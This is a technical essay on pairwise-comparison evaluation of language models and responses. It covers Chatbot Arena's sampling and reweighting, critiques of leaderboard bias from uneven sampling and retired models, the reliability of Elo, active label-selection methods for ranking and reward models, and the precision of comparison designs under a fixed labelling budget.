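Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, proposed choosing each pair in proportion to how much one more vote would narrow the confidence interval for its win rate:

P(pair) ∝ √(V/n) − √(V/(n + 1)),

where n is the number of votes the pair already has and V is the estimated variance. If two pairs have the same V, one with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to come up as one with 400. This steep fall keeps the rule from concentrating on a few pairs. If the variances stayed fixed, a pair with four times the variance of another would end up with only about a third more votes.

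In a simulation based on 213,576 real votes, estimating the pairs' win rates to a given precision took 4,400 votes with the rule and 6,800 with random pairs, or 54% more. Estimating the Bradley–Terry scores, which determine the ranking, took 16,400 votes with the rule and 17,200 with random pairs, only 5% more.

Any uneven sampling rule can also change the scores, since the closest Bradley–Terry fit depends on which pairs have the most labels. Chiang and colleagues correct for this with inverse-probability weighting, dividing each vote's contribution to the fit by the probability of drawing its pair. A vote on a pair drawn 1% of the time counts ten times as much as a vote on a pair drawn 10% of the time, so every pair has about the same total weight. They aim to estimate the scores that an even round robin would give.

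### A three-model example

Suppose that B beats A 60% of the time and C 65% of the time. These results imply that A should beat C about 55% of the time, but A has an unusual advantage over C and wins 80%. The platform happens to show A with C in 800 of 1,000 battles:

| Pair | Votes | Win rate | Weight per vote | Weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 100 | A wins 40% | 10 | 1,000 |
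| B against C | 100 | B wins 65% | 10 | 1,000 |
| A against C | 800 | A wins 80% | 1.25 | 1,000 |

With C's score set to 0, the Bradley–Terry fits are:

| Fit | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without weights | 1.29 | 1.21 | 0 |
| With weights | 0.93 | 1.01 | 0 |

Without weights, A comes first because the fit mostly reflects the pairing in which A does best. With weights, B comes first, in line with the average win rates of 62.5% for B and 60% for A. The same error would occur if the platform favoured no single pair but showed C more often, so that A–C and B–C each had three times as many votes as A–B.

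The weights limit A's advantage over C to one of A's two pairings, as a round robin would, but they do not remove it. The weighted fit still predicts that A wins 48% of its battles with B instead of 40%.

Weighting also makes the scores noisier. The gap between A and B depends heavily on the 100 votes between them, so it is roughly as uncertain as it would be with 350 votes spread evenly over the three pairs. A platform that intends to weight its votes therefore has a reason to avoid very uneven sampling.

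If the platform never shows A with B, there are no votes between them to reweight. With only two pairs left, the scores fit both win rates exactly whatever the weights are. A then leads B by 0.77, which implies A would win 68% of their battles, although it would really win 40%. This is why Chiang and colleagues' confidence intervals require the probability of showing each pair to stay above some positive minimum. This is the positivity condition from causal inference, applied to pairs of models.

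### How unevenly the Arena sampled

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million battles involving 243 public models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They found no sign that the Arena was using Chiang and colleagues' sampling rule. The busiest models from Google and OpenAI each took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with 22% for xAI's, 17.9% for Meta's and 3.3% for the small start-up Reka's. If 40 models had equal chances, each would take part in 5% of battles.

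These are the highest daily figures in a sample of about 5,800 battles from three months, so chance probably inflates them. Even so, chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 34% to 3.3%.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* confirms that the platform shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, to improve visitors' experience. LMArena says the biggest labs benefit because they often have several of the best models. It disputes other parts of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, including its claims about the effect of letting companies test many unreleased versions and publish only the best score. That practice could inflate a score even if every model had the same partners.

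Uneven sampling of this kind can largely be corrected, as long as every pair is sometimes sampled and the fit uses the weights. It isn't clear that the published scores always used them. Chiang and colleagues described reweighting in 2024, but LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which announced the release of new scoring code, lists it among the improvements of the previous few months.

### Retired models

Retirement is harder to correct, because it reduces a pair's probability of being sampled to zero. Singh and colleagues found that the Arena had cut the sampling rate of 205 of the 243 models to nearly zero, though it officially listed only 47 as retired in its code. That left 38 in regular use, so a new model would likely be compared with at most 16% of the 243. The Arena had retired 80% of proprietary models and 87.8% of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

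A chain of models that overlapped in time can still link a new model to a retired one, but small exaggerations along the chain add up, as they can with adaptively paired essays.

Visitors' prompts also change. The share of non-English prompts rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A retired model's results reflect only the prompts submitted while it was active, but they still affect the scores of the models it was compared with.

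Singh and colleagues simulated this with four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. The first 1,000 battles used mostly the first task, and the next 1,000 used more of the second. When D was retired halfway through, B and C ranked higher than they did when all four models stayed, and A and D ranked lower.

For example, B would beat D 55% of the time overall if they had equal numbers of battles on each task. If D left after facing B only on the first task, B's recorded win rate against D would stay at 90%. Larger weights can't correct this, because they only make the existing votes count more.

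Another simulation isolated the effect of missing pairs. Seven models had fixed true scores, and the votes followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The fitted ranking was correct when 2,000 battles were spread over all the pairs, but it misplaced four of the seven models when only some pairs could be compared.

Such a fit gives finite, unique scores only if, however one divides the models into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. Singh and colleagues cite this condition, which Ford proved in 1957 and which is stricter than requiring a connected graph. If it holds and the Bradley–Terry model is correct, enough votes will eventually produce the correct ranking, even if many pairs are never compared directly.

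Neither simulation measures how much retirement has distorted the real leaderboard. The first uses tasks on which the models' strengths differ greatly. Singh and colleagues warn that the Arena's graph could become disconnected, but they do not show that it has. In its reply, LMArena promises to mark retired models more clearly but does not discuss either simulation.

An earlier case, from 2023, provides a small real test. The March version of GPT-4 scored 1201, and the June version that replaced it scored 1152. LMSYS suspected that the March version might have benefited from never being compared with newer models, or that the visitors had changed. It brought the March version back, and after 1,000 new votes, including some from direct comparisons with the June version, the March version was still performing well. Retirement therefore probably did not explain most of the gap, though 1,000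 votes spread over several opponents can't rule out a smaller effect.

### Elo under a wrong model

*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) tested whether the Bradley–Terry model fits eight datasets, including chess, tennis and 1.49 million Arena battles between 129 models. If the model is correct, extra information about the two players, learned from other games, should not improve its predictions. It improved them in all eight datasets. In the Arena data, the first version of the test found no misfit, but a version designed for datasets with many games per player did (p = 0.001).

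With so many votes, even a small misfit is detectable. Elo's average prediction error (log loss) on the Arena data was 0.6607, compared with 0.693 for guessing 50% every time. A more flexible method that allows cycles scored 0.6611, and one that estimates every pair separately scored 0.6619, so the extra flexibility did not improve vote predictions.

Tang and colleagues explain Elo's performance by treating it as online gradient descent, a method that makes a small correction after each error. If the corrections shrink at a suitable rate, Elo's average error approaches that of the fixed scores that best fit the whole record. This holds even when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong and the pairing rule keeps changing. But the fixed scores that best predict the games played may not rank the players correctly.

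The Bradley–Terry ranking depends on how players are paired. Tang and colleagues prove that if the two players in each game are drawn independently, the fit ranks players by their average win rate against opponents drawn the same way. Some players can appear more often than others, as long as their chance of appearing doesn't depend on the opponent. In Chatbot Arena, it did depend on the opponent. The scores of the two models in a battle had a correlation of 0.37, so strong models met each other more often than they would have under independent draws.

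An example with five players shows how badly this can go wrong. Player 1 is the best and player 5 the worst, and a better player does at least as well as a weaker one against every opponent. Only four of the ten pairs ever meet, in equal numbers:

| Pair that meets | First player wins | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 99% | 4.60 |
| 2 against 4 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 4 against 5 | 51% | 0.04 |
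| 3 against 5 | 99% | 4.60 |

Adding up the gaps from player 5 gives scores of 5.48, 0.89, 4.60, 0.04 and 0 for players 1 to 5. These scores predict that player 3 would win about 98% of games against player 2, but player 2 would actually win 60% of them.

Player 3 gains from meeting only player 5, which it beats 99% of the time. Player 2 would beat player 5 just as often, but the two are connected only through player 4, which barely beats player 5. The graph has no cycles, so nothing in the fit reveals the error. Reweighting would change nothing, because the four pairs with votes already have equal weight and the other six have no votes.

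Tang and colleagues then simulated 10,000 games and calculated confidence intervals by resampling the results, as the Arena had done. The interval was 4.18 to 4.68 for player 3 and 0.72 to 1.17 for player 2. These intervals measure only the luck in the games that took place, so they don't overlap even though they put the players in the wrong order. The Arena's graph is much denser than this among models active at the same time. The example is closer to the case of two models from different years, which are linked only through a chain of other models.

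### Sampling and scoring rules in 2026

The Arena now samples models more evenly. In September 2025, LMArena's policy was to show models with high or uncertain scores more often. By April 2026, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), public models typically had an equal chance of selection, with adjustments such as extra battles for new and leading models. A later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps the uniform rule and allows adjustments "for leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". Arena also publicly lists every retired model.

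Reweighting can't keep the scores unbiased when some pairs have a sampling probability of zero, unless the Bradley–Terry model is correct. Retired models are never paired with new ones, and unreleased models are never paired with each other because every battle must include at least one public model. All three versions therefore go too far in stating that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set".

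Arena has also begun to correct for some effects of context. Since March 2026, it has turned 10% of ordinary chats with a single model into battles between two randomly chosen models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, these votes have counted towards the scores since May 12, 2026. They favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models made by the same company as the one that had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to the model, so the log-odds that A beats B become

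s(A) − s(B) + position term + same-company term.

The fit can estimate the same-company term because users sometimes chat with a model after chatting with another model from the same company, and sometimes after chatting with a rival's model. A partner's spillover never varies separately from the partner, so it stays in the scores. Effects specific to a pair of models also remain in the results.

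Small differences in rank may also be noise. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model under different names, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was within the expected noise. Arena now reports a "rank spread" beside each rank. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose entire confidence interval lies above its own, and its worst possible rank is one plus the number of models that could be above it.

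In the example results published with Arena-Rank, OpenAI's o3 is fourth with 1,079 points and an interval of 1,073 to 1,086. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro is clearly above it, and five lower-ranked models have intervals that overlap o3's. Its rank spread therefore runs from second to at least ninth. This range accounts for chance in the votes but not for the kind of error in the five-player example. More votes on the same pairs would narrow the intervals without correcting that error.

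## Active selection of responses with randomly chosen partners

Swiss pairing, TrueSkill and the essay software all use earlier results to choose a response's partner. Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, use earlier results only to decide which responses need more labels. Each of those responses is then compared with a random partner from the whole pool. This saves labels on responses whose position is already clear.

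### Finding the best two of five

The algorithm sorts responses into groups of fixed sizes by average win rate. The groups might be the top ten and the rest, or groups of one, which give a full ranking. The user also sets δ, the acceptable chance of any mistake. Each round has three steps:

1. Every response without a group meets one partner, drawn evenly from all the other responses, including those that already have a group.
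2. The algorithm updates the response's estimated average win rate, which is its share of wins in these comparisons.
3. A response gets a group once its estimate is clear of the boundary by a set margin. To enter the top two, for example, it must exceed the third-highest estimate by more than the margin. To be ruled out, it must fall below the second-highest by more than the margin.

The algorithm stops when every response has a group.

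The margin shrinks as labels accumulate. After t rounds with n responses it is 4α, where

α = √( ln(125 n ln(1.12t) / δ) / t ).

With this α, every estimate stays within α of the true rate in every round with probability at least 1 − δ. The algorithm can therefore check the estimates after each round while keeping its risk of error at or below δ. Heckel and colleagues found that this margin is very cautious. In a simulation with five responses, the smaller margin √( ln((n/3)(ln t + 1)/δ) / t ) also kept the error rate within δ.

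The five responses had average win rates of 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%, and the task was to find the best two. The table shows when each response is assigned to a group, given the smaller margin, δ = 10%, and estimates that all equal the true rates.

| Response | Average win rate | Gap that decides its group | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40 points above C | 27 |
| B | 70% | 20 points above C | 115 |
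| C | 50% | 20 points below B | 115 |
| D | 30% | 40 points below B | 27 |
| E | 10% | 60 points below B | 12 |

Active selection takes 296 labels in total, compared with 575 if every response received the 115 labels that B and C need. With the cautious margin, active selection would take about 11,300 labels.

Each result counts only for the response that drew the partner. After round 27, only B and C are still drawing partners. If results also counted for the partner, B's record would include C twice as often as A, D or E, and its share of wins would no longer estimate its average win rate.

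The guarantee covers the group assignments but not the scores. A response is often assigned to its group during a run of good or bad luck, so responses that stop being compared early tend to have recorded win rates that are slightly too extreme.

### What the random partner does

Write M_ij for the chance that response i beats response j. If i's partner is equally likely to be any of the other n − 1 responses, i's chance of winning is

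τ_i = 1/(n − 1) × Σ_j M_ij,

which is its average win rate. Each label is then like a toss of a coin that lands heads with probability τ_i. This is true for any set of win rates, so the method does not need the Bradley–Terry model.

Pair-specific effects average out too. If a response beats 19 of its 20 possible partners 70% of the time and the other one only 20% of the time, its average win rate across all 20 is still 67.5%. If that one partner were the fixed baseline, the response's recorded win rate would be 20%.

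The margin also accounts for chance in the draw of partners. Each label uses a newly drawn partner, so the chance of drawing a weak one is part of the random noise in that label, and collecting more labels reduces it along with the other noise. In the five-player example from the Arena's data problems, the confidence intervals were narrow but wrong because each player kept meeting the same one or two opponents.

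Spillover remains part of the score, as in every design that uses win-or-lose labels.

### How many labels it takes

To find the top k responses, let Δ_i be the distance between response i's average win rate and the nearest rate on the other side of the boundary. The number of labels is then roughly proportional to

Σ_i 1/Δ_i²,

multiplied by a factor that grows with the logarithm of n/δ. The gap is squared because halving it means halving the error in the estimate, which takes four times as many labels. In the five-response example, the sum is 65, of which B and C contribute 50.

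Heckel and colleagues also proved that when all win rates are between 37.5% and 62.5%, any method that is reliable without assuming a model needs a number of labels at least proportional to the same sum. Their algorithm is therefore within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

If every response gets the same number of labels, each gets as many as the hardest one to place needs, and the sum becomes n/Δ², where Δ is the gap at the boundary. The two sums are equal when all the top responses have one average win rate and all the others have another, because every response is then equally hard to place. Active choice saves no labels in that case.

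When the task is to find the top ten of 100 responses with evenly spaced win rates, the active sum is about 31 times smaller, because only a few responses are near the top-ten cutoff. The saving disappears when the task is to rank all the responses, because every response has a neighbour equally close. Active choice is therefore more useful for finding the top responses than for scoring every response accurately.

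### Why assuming a model gains little

If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, it seems wasteful to ignore it. The model can use the strength of each partner and can link responses that have never met. Yet Heckel and colleagues proved that even a method designed only for data that follow the model needs, on average, at least

c × ln(1/(2δ)) × Σ_i 1/Δ_i²

labels. For the Bradley–Terry model, c is 0.164 when all win rates are between 37.5% and 62.5%, and 0.07 when they are between 25% and 75%. Assuming the model can therefore reduce the number of labels by a logarithmic factor at most, apart from constants.

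The model allows any one response's score to change while the others stay the same, so labels comparing other responses provide no information about such a change. If the change is just large enough to move the response across the boundary, each label that includes it provides information proportional only to Δ_i², so about 1/Δ_i² such labels are needed, with or without the model.

Constant factors matter in practice, since a lab would care about halving its labelling costs. For essays with a moderate spread of true scores, close partners gave nearly twice as much information per label as random ones, a gain the theorem does not rule out.

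The lower bound is also almost uninformative when some results are nearly certain. If win rates range from 1% to 99%, the formula for c gives about 0.000008. With a judge who never makes errors, a knockout tournament finds the best of 100 responses in 99 comparisons. The random-partner algorithm needs on the order of n² ln n comparisons for the same task, or about 46,000 before constants, because neighbours in the ranking differ by only one percentage point in average win rate. If a method paired neighbours directly, the better one would win every time.

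Algorithms that rely on the Bradley–Terry model can do badly when the model is wrong. Heckel and colleagues simulated ten responses that followed the model, then replaced a growing share of the pairwise win rates with random numbers. Two algorithms that use the model's structure needed many more labels and often picked the wrong winner, even after small departures from the model. The random-partner algorithm kept working. It also did as well as the other two or better when the model was correct, unless some win rates were close to 100%.

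### Choosing the whole pair for its information

Most active methods choose both responses, as the Arena's proposed sampling rule did. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (Webb and Picinali, 2025) used simulations to compare six procedures for listening tests with 8, 16 or 32 sounds. One of them, Hybrid-MST, calculates how much each possible comparison is expected to change the estimated scores and chooses the most informative pairs. Sort-MST, the paper's own method, keeps Elo scores and favours pairs with similar scores. Each of its rounds uses a set of pairs that connects all the sounds without forming a cycle, so 32 sounds take 31 comparisons.

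Hybrid-MST gave the most reliable scores among the established methods. Sort-MST gave the most accurate rankings, and its scores were about as accurate as Hybrid-MST's in many conditions. Swiss pairing also did well with 16 or more sounds, while repeated knockout tournaments did no better than random pairing. When judgements were very noisy, Swiss pairing and Sort-MST could beat Hybrid-MST, perhaps because the noise made its predictions of which pairs would be informative less accurate.

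The simulation gave each sound one true score and added random errors. It contained no pair-specific effects, so methods that mostly pair neighbours were not penalised for their narrow choice of partners. None of the six methods combined an actively chosen sound with a random partner.

### Active selection for reward models

The random-partner algorithm suits a leaderboard or a small pool of answers. A lab training a reward model has thousands of new answers and can't collect 115 labels for each. It has to use the reward network to share information between answers, so active methods look for the pairs whose labels would be most informative about the network's parameters.

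In the toy reward model from earlier, a safety warning is worth w points and each extra hundred words v points. Write z for the difference in features between the two answers, so z is (1, 1) if the first answer has the only warning and is a hundred words longer. The Fisher information, which measures how precisely the labels determine w and v, is the matrix

I = Σ p(1 − p) z zᵀ,

where p is the predicted chance that the first answer wins. D-optimal selection chooses the pairs that give this matrix the largest determinant. Any number of labels with z = (1, 1) leave the determinant at zero, because they reveal only w + v. If one label has z = (1, 1), another has z = (1, −1) and both results are predicted to be even, the determinant is 0.25. If the model is 99% sure of the second result, the determinant is only 0.01. The rule therefore prefers pairs that differ in new ways and whose results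 are uncertain.

The selection rule also relies on the model's own predictions. If the model's prediction for a pair is confident but wrong because its features don't capture an effect specific to that pair, the rule will tend to avoid the comparison that would reveal the mistake.

*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) applies D-optimal selection to the last-layer features of a reward model. In each round, the researchers drew 500 prompts with ten answers each, which gives 22,500 possible pairs within prompts. The selection rule chose between 125 and 1,000 pairs from a random sample of 20,000 of these. They compared eight selection rules using three language models and two sets of prompts. Reward models learned fastest and most steadily with D-optimal selection and a version of it that accounts for earlier labels. The paper reports learning curves but no single figure for the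 number of labels saved.

This design could compare a response with several partners. In a two-dimensional illustration, D-optimal selection often compared many points with the same one, creating small stars in the comparison graph. But the experiment's labels came from existing reward models, which score each response separately. A partner could not change a response's score, so the experiment could not show whether extra partners help average out partner effects.

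Choosing which prompts to label can matter too. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) describes a rule that finds the pair of answers to each prompt whose score difference is most uncertain, then labels the prompt where that uncertainty is largest. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the paper's bound on the chatbot's loss of quality falls as 1/√T with T labels, so halving the bound takes four times as many labels.

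They also show that choosing prompts at random can fail. In their example, all prompts but one depend on the same feature. With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, random selection has at least a 98% chance of producing a reward model that prefers the wrong answer on the remaining prompt. This failure is less serious than it sounds, because quality is measured by the loss on the worst prompt and the model would do fine on the other 9,999. In experiments with two small language models, active selection gave better results than random selection on the same budget. This result does not measure how many labels active selection saves. Under the selection rule, a response can be compared with several partners if its prompt has more than two responses.

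Das and colleagues describe a method closer to the random-partner algorithm, from *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (2023). It actively chooses the prompt and one answer and draws the other at random, to find the answer with the highest average win rate. Das and colleagues object that random partners may waste labels. They also point out that the method assumes both the reward and the average win rate are linear in the same features, which is generally false under the Bradley–Terry model.

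They aim to find the answer that beats every other answer. They state that this answer also has the highest average win rate, which is true under the Bradley–Terry model but not in general. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. A's average win rate is then 51%, while B's is 69.5%. A lab that wants a score to hold across partners would prefer B.

In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) give each prompt two fixed answers, so every response has exactly one partner and the only choice is which pairs to label. Their simpler rule picks the pair whose confidence interval for the score difference would have to shrink most to exclude zero. If one difference is 2 ± 1.5 and another is 0.2 ± 0.6, the rule picks the second, because the first interval already excludes zero. Das and colleagues' rule would pick the first, because its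 interval is wider.

This is the same idea as dropping a response once its group is clear, and it reduces the number of labels in the same way. In a constructed example with d unrelated pairs, one of them nearly tied with a score difference of ε, labelling by uncertainty alone takes about d/ε² labels, while the new rule takes about d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. On real preference data from Anthropic, selecting pairs with the rule gave better predictions of held-out preferences than five alternatives, including random and D-optimal selection. The rule also did better than all five at picking the best of eight answers, though some of the confidence intervals included zero.

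Zhao and Jun's confidence formula requires that earlier results do not influence which pairs are chosen. Their more elaborate algorithm meets this condition by collecting new labels on all the chosen pairs at the end and fitting the final model only to those labels. The simpler rule skips this step, so the formula does not strictly apply to it. Analysts who ignored a similar problem in adaptive essay pairing overestimated reliability.

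*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest measured savings. Thirty language models answered each prompt, and a selection rule chose one pair of answers to label, so again each labeled response had only one partner. The table shows the improvement over the starting model on a test of reward models, and the average improvement on four tests of chatbots trained directly on the pairs. The researchers treat differences below 0.02 in the reward-model column and 0.008 in the chatbot column as noise.

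| Rule for choosing the pair | Reward model | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| Most uncertain result (InfoMax) | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| Two answers that are probably strong (DTS) | 0.224 | 0.023 |
| One probably strong, one probably weak (DRTS) | 0.312 | 0.127 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 0.339 | 0.120 |

The best rules choose pairs with a wide gap in quality, although the information formula for a single comparison gives higher scores to pairs with a narrow gap. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that wide gaps give a less noisy training signal. For chatbots, 5,000 to 10,000 such pairs worked better than 60,000 random ones. Reward models needed about 40,000 actively selected pairs to match the full dataset, only a third fewer. Choosing the most uncertain pairs did not significantly improve the reward model over random choice.

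None of these four papers on reward models tested for partner effects. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the judge rated each answer separately and the higher rating won, so the labels could not contain spillover or pair-specific effects. The savings therefore reflect how quickly a network can learn a fixed score for each answer, and may not carry over to judges who see both answers side by side.

Adaptive comparisons by people can at least reveal contradictions. In *Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences*, Van Buskirk, Hohmann and colleagues (2026) asked 3,510 US academics to compare journals and conferences where they would like to publish. Each person made about 46 comparisons, typically among about 15 venues, enough for up to 32 independent cycles. Only 3.3% of the comparisons contradicted the ranking fitted to the same person's choices. Pair-specific effects were therefore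 rarely strong enough to reverse a choice, but smaller ones could have gone unnoticed. People may also judge familiar journals more consistently than two new answers.

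## The designs compared on one labelling budget

With active selection, the number of labels depends on the results. A fixed design is easier to assess because the researcher chooses every pair in advance and can work out how precise the scores will be before collecting any labels. Suppose a lab has 13 responses to one prompt and a budget of 156 labels. It could label all 78 pairs twice, use one response as a baseline and compare each of the other 12 with it 13 times, or arrange the responses in a ring and label each of the 13 neighbouring pairs 12 times.

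### Precision from 156 labels

Assume for now that each label measures the difference between two scores, plus a random error with variance 1, and that there are no pair-specific effects. Least squares then gives these variances for the estimated difference between two scores:

| Design | Pairs | Labels per pair | Independent cycles | Variance, lowest to highest | Average variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
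| Round robin | 78 | 2 | 66 | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| Six partners each | 39 | 4 | 27 | 0.077 to 0.090 | 0.083 |
| Four partners each | 26 | 6 | 14 | 0.077 to 0.097 | 0.089 |
| Fixed baseline | 12 | 13 | 0 | 0.077 to 0.154 | 0.142 |
| Ring | 13 | 12 | 1 | 0.077 to 0.269 | 0.194 |

The second and third rows are partial round robins. The responses are arranged in a circle, and each is compared, in both directions, with those 1, 3 and 4 places away (for six partners) or 1 and 5 places away (for four).

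Bailey and Cameron (2011), in *Using graphs to find the best block designs*, explain how to read these variances off the comparison graph. If every label is replaced with a one-ohm resistor, the variance of a score difference equals the effective resistance between the two responses, which is the resistance of the whole network measured between them. Resistances in a row add up, and parallel routes lower the total.

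In the fixed-baseline design, 13 parallel resistors link each other response to the baseline, so the resistance between them is 1/13, or 0.077. Current between two non-baseline responses passes through the baseline, which doubles the resistance to 0.154. In the ring, two responses on opposite sides are connected by one route of six links and another of seven. Each link has a resistance of 1/12, so the two routes in parallel have a resistance of 0.269.

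In the round robin, two labels link any two responses directly, and 11 other routes pass through a third response. The direct link has a conductance of 2 and each indirect route has half that, so the total conductance is 2 + 11 = 13 and the resistance is again 1/13. The two direct labels therefore supply only 2/13 of the evidence about how A compares with B, and the rest comes from their results against other responses.

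The lowest variance is the same in every row because of a theorem that Bailey and Cameron credit to Foster (1948). It states that if each directly linked pair has one resistor, the resistances across those pairs add up to the number of responses minus one. With 156 labels spread equally over the chosen pairs, the average variance for a labelled pair is therefore 12/156, or 0.077, whichever pairs the lab chooses. The designs differ only in how well they estimate the differences between responses that were never compared directly.

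Bailey and Cameron show that the fixed baseline gives the lowest average variance among designs with the fewest possible pairs. With one more pair, the lab can compare three responses with each other and each of the other ten with the same one of those three. This design has an average variance of 0.145 and includes one cycle for a consistency check. The ring also uses one more pair than the fixed baseline, but it is a poor choice.

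The ring is the best 13-pair design by another common criterion, the volume of the joint confidence region for all the scores. A ring has the lowest average variance only for pools of up to eight responses. When a computer search in the early 1980s found lopsided designs for slightly larger pools, some readers assumed the program had an error, because statisticians expected the best design to use every item about equally often.

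That expectation is nearly right for designs with more pairs. The six-partner design uses half the pairs of the round robin, yet its average variance is only 8% higher. Bailey and Cameron cite work suggesting that in large pools, random graphs in which responses have nearly equal numbers of partners come close to the lowest average variance when there are more than three or four pairs per response.

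### Twenty-six blocks of four

The lab could also show four responses at a time. Running the 13-screen balanced design twice gives 26 screens, with every pair appearing on two of them. Each screen contains six pairs, so the design supplies 156 pairwise results, the same number as the round robin. The comparison graph also has the same 66 independent cycles, though cycles within one screen still can't reveal a contradiction.

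Screens of four responses give less precise scores than the round robin. Suppose a judge rates each of the four responses with an independent error, and the difference between two ratings has variance 1, as a label did above. The variance of a score difference is then 0.154, twice the round robin's, because the six differences on a screen share only four errors. An analyst who treats them as six independent labels will report a variance of 0.077 and standard errors that are 29% too small.

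But judges read only 104 answers on 26 screens with the blocks, compared with 312 on 156 screens with the round robin. If the lab used 78 blocks, which also take 312 readings, the variance would fall to 0.051, a third below the round robin's. This assumes that judges are as accurate with four answers on a screen as with two, and that a striking answer does not change how they compare the others.

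### From numerical margins to wins and losses

A win-or-lose label contains less information than a margin with unit noise. Each label contributes at most 0.25 units, as in the essay studies, so the variances on the log-odds scale are at least four times those in the table. For two similar responses in the round robin, the variance is at least 0.308 and the standard error at least 0.55. The gap between them must reach about 1.1, or a 75% win rate, to be twice its standard error. For the most distant responses in the ring, the standard error is at least 1.04.

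Recent theory supports carrying the resistance calculation over to the Bradley–Terry model. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, bound the error of every score difference at once. Apart from constants, their bound for responses i and j is

√(R_ij ln n) + (ln n)²/λ,

where n is the number of responses and R_ij is the effective resistance between i and j. The number λ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian, this time built from label counts. The first term is the familiar error for that pair, and the second comes from treating a curved likelihood as if it were a parabola.

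For the 156 labels, λ is 26 in the round robin, 13 with a fixed baseline and 2.7 in the ring, so the second term is more than nine times as large in the ring as in the round robin. The result applies to large pools and leaves the constants unspecified, so it doesn't give the size of either term for 13 responses. Han and colleagues don't need to assume that responses have similar numbers of partners. Earlier proofs usually required this assumption, which a fixed-baseline design violates.

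Having few labels also makes infinite scores more likely, since a response may win all of them. A response that truly beats the baseline 90% of the time has a 25% chance of winning all 13 of its labels. If it beats every partner in the round robin 90% of the time, it has an 8% chance of winning all 24.

### When a round robin is expensive

Splitting 156 labels over all 78 pairs does not reduce precision, so a lab with a small pool has little reason to prefer fewer pairs. The round robin needs many more labels if the lab wants an accurate result for every pair. Estimating the win rate of one evenly matched pair with a standard error of five percentage points takes 100 labels. At that rate, all 78 pairs need 7,800 labels, while the 12 pairs of a fixed-baseline design need 1,200.

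A round robin also needs many labels in a large pool: 499,500 for 1,000 responses, even with one label per pair. Accurate scores don't require all those pairs. If each response is compared once with each of 26 random partners, the lab needs 13,000 labels, and the average variance of a score difference is about 0.080, close to the 0.077 that the round robin gave for 13 responses. Because the number of labels per response can stay roughly constant as the pool grows, the total can rise roughly in proportion to the pool size, rather than with its square as in a round robin.

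### Spreading labels over partners

These calculations assume that the score model is correct. With pair-specific effects, the number of partners matters even when the number of labels is fixed.

Suppose the lab wants A's average win rate against P possible partners. For each partner, the deviation g is A's true win rate against that partner, adjusted for the partner's strength, minus A's average. The deviations sum to zero over the pool, and their variance S² is the sum of their squares divided by P − 1. The lab draws d partners at random and collects m labels with each.

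The average of d randomly drawn deviations has variance (S²/d)(1 − d/P). The factor 1 − d/P appears because the lab draws each partner only once, and it reaches zero when A meets the whole pool. The labels add their own noise. If one label has variance v, the average of dm labels has noise of variance v/(dm). The squared standard error of A's average is therefore

(S²/d)(1 − d/P) + v/(dm).

Take 12 possible partners, deviations with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points (S = 0.10), and nearly even matches (v = 0.25):

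| Partners | Standard error with 24 labels | Standard error with 240 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.140 | 0.101 |
| 2 | 0.121 | 0.072 |
| 4 | 0.110 | 0.052 |
| 6 | 0.106 | 0.043 |
| 12 | 0.102 | 0.032 |

With a single partner, collecting ten times as many labels reduces the error only from 0.140 to 0.101, and even an unlimited number would leave it at 0.096. Twelve partners with two labels each do as well as one partner with 240 labels.

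With 24 labels, going from one partner to twelve lowers the standard error by 27%, and four partners provide most of that gain. If S were 0.03, the standard error would be 0.106 with one partner and 0.102 with twelve, a difference that few labs would notice. Spreading labels across partners helps more when a lab collects more labels per response.

The realistic value of S for single answers to one prompt is unclear. For whole systems on AlpacaEval, the observed and predicted win rates typically differed by two or three points, partly by chance. With S = 0.02, 19 possible partners and 805 labels, a single baseline gives a standard error of about 2.6 points, while spreading the labels over all 19 gives 1.8. This modest gain is consistent with the round robin's small advantage over an average baseline on AlpacaEval.

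If the lab skips the adjustment for partner strength, differences in strength add to S. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 0.20 and are independent of the other deviations. With one partner and 24 labels, the standard error rises from 0.140 to 0.237. With all 12 partners, it stays at 0.102 because A has met every partner equally often.

A round robin removes the first term only for the current pool. A reward model has to score new answers, so the 12 partners are a sample from a much larger population. The factor 1 − d/P is then close to 1, and the standard error with 12 partners and 240 labels is 0.043 instead of 0.032. The formula also assumes randomly drawn partners, so it may understate the error for Swiss pairing and other close matching.

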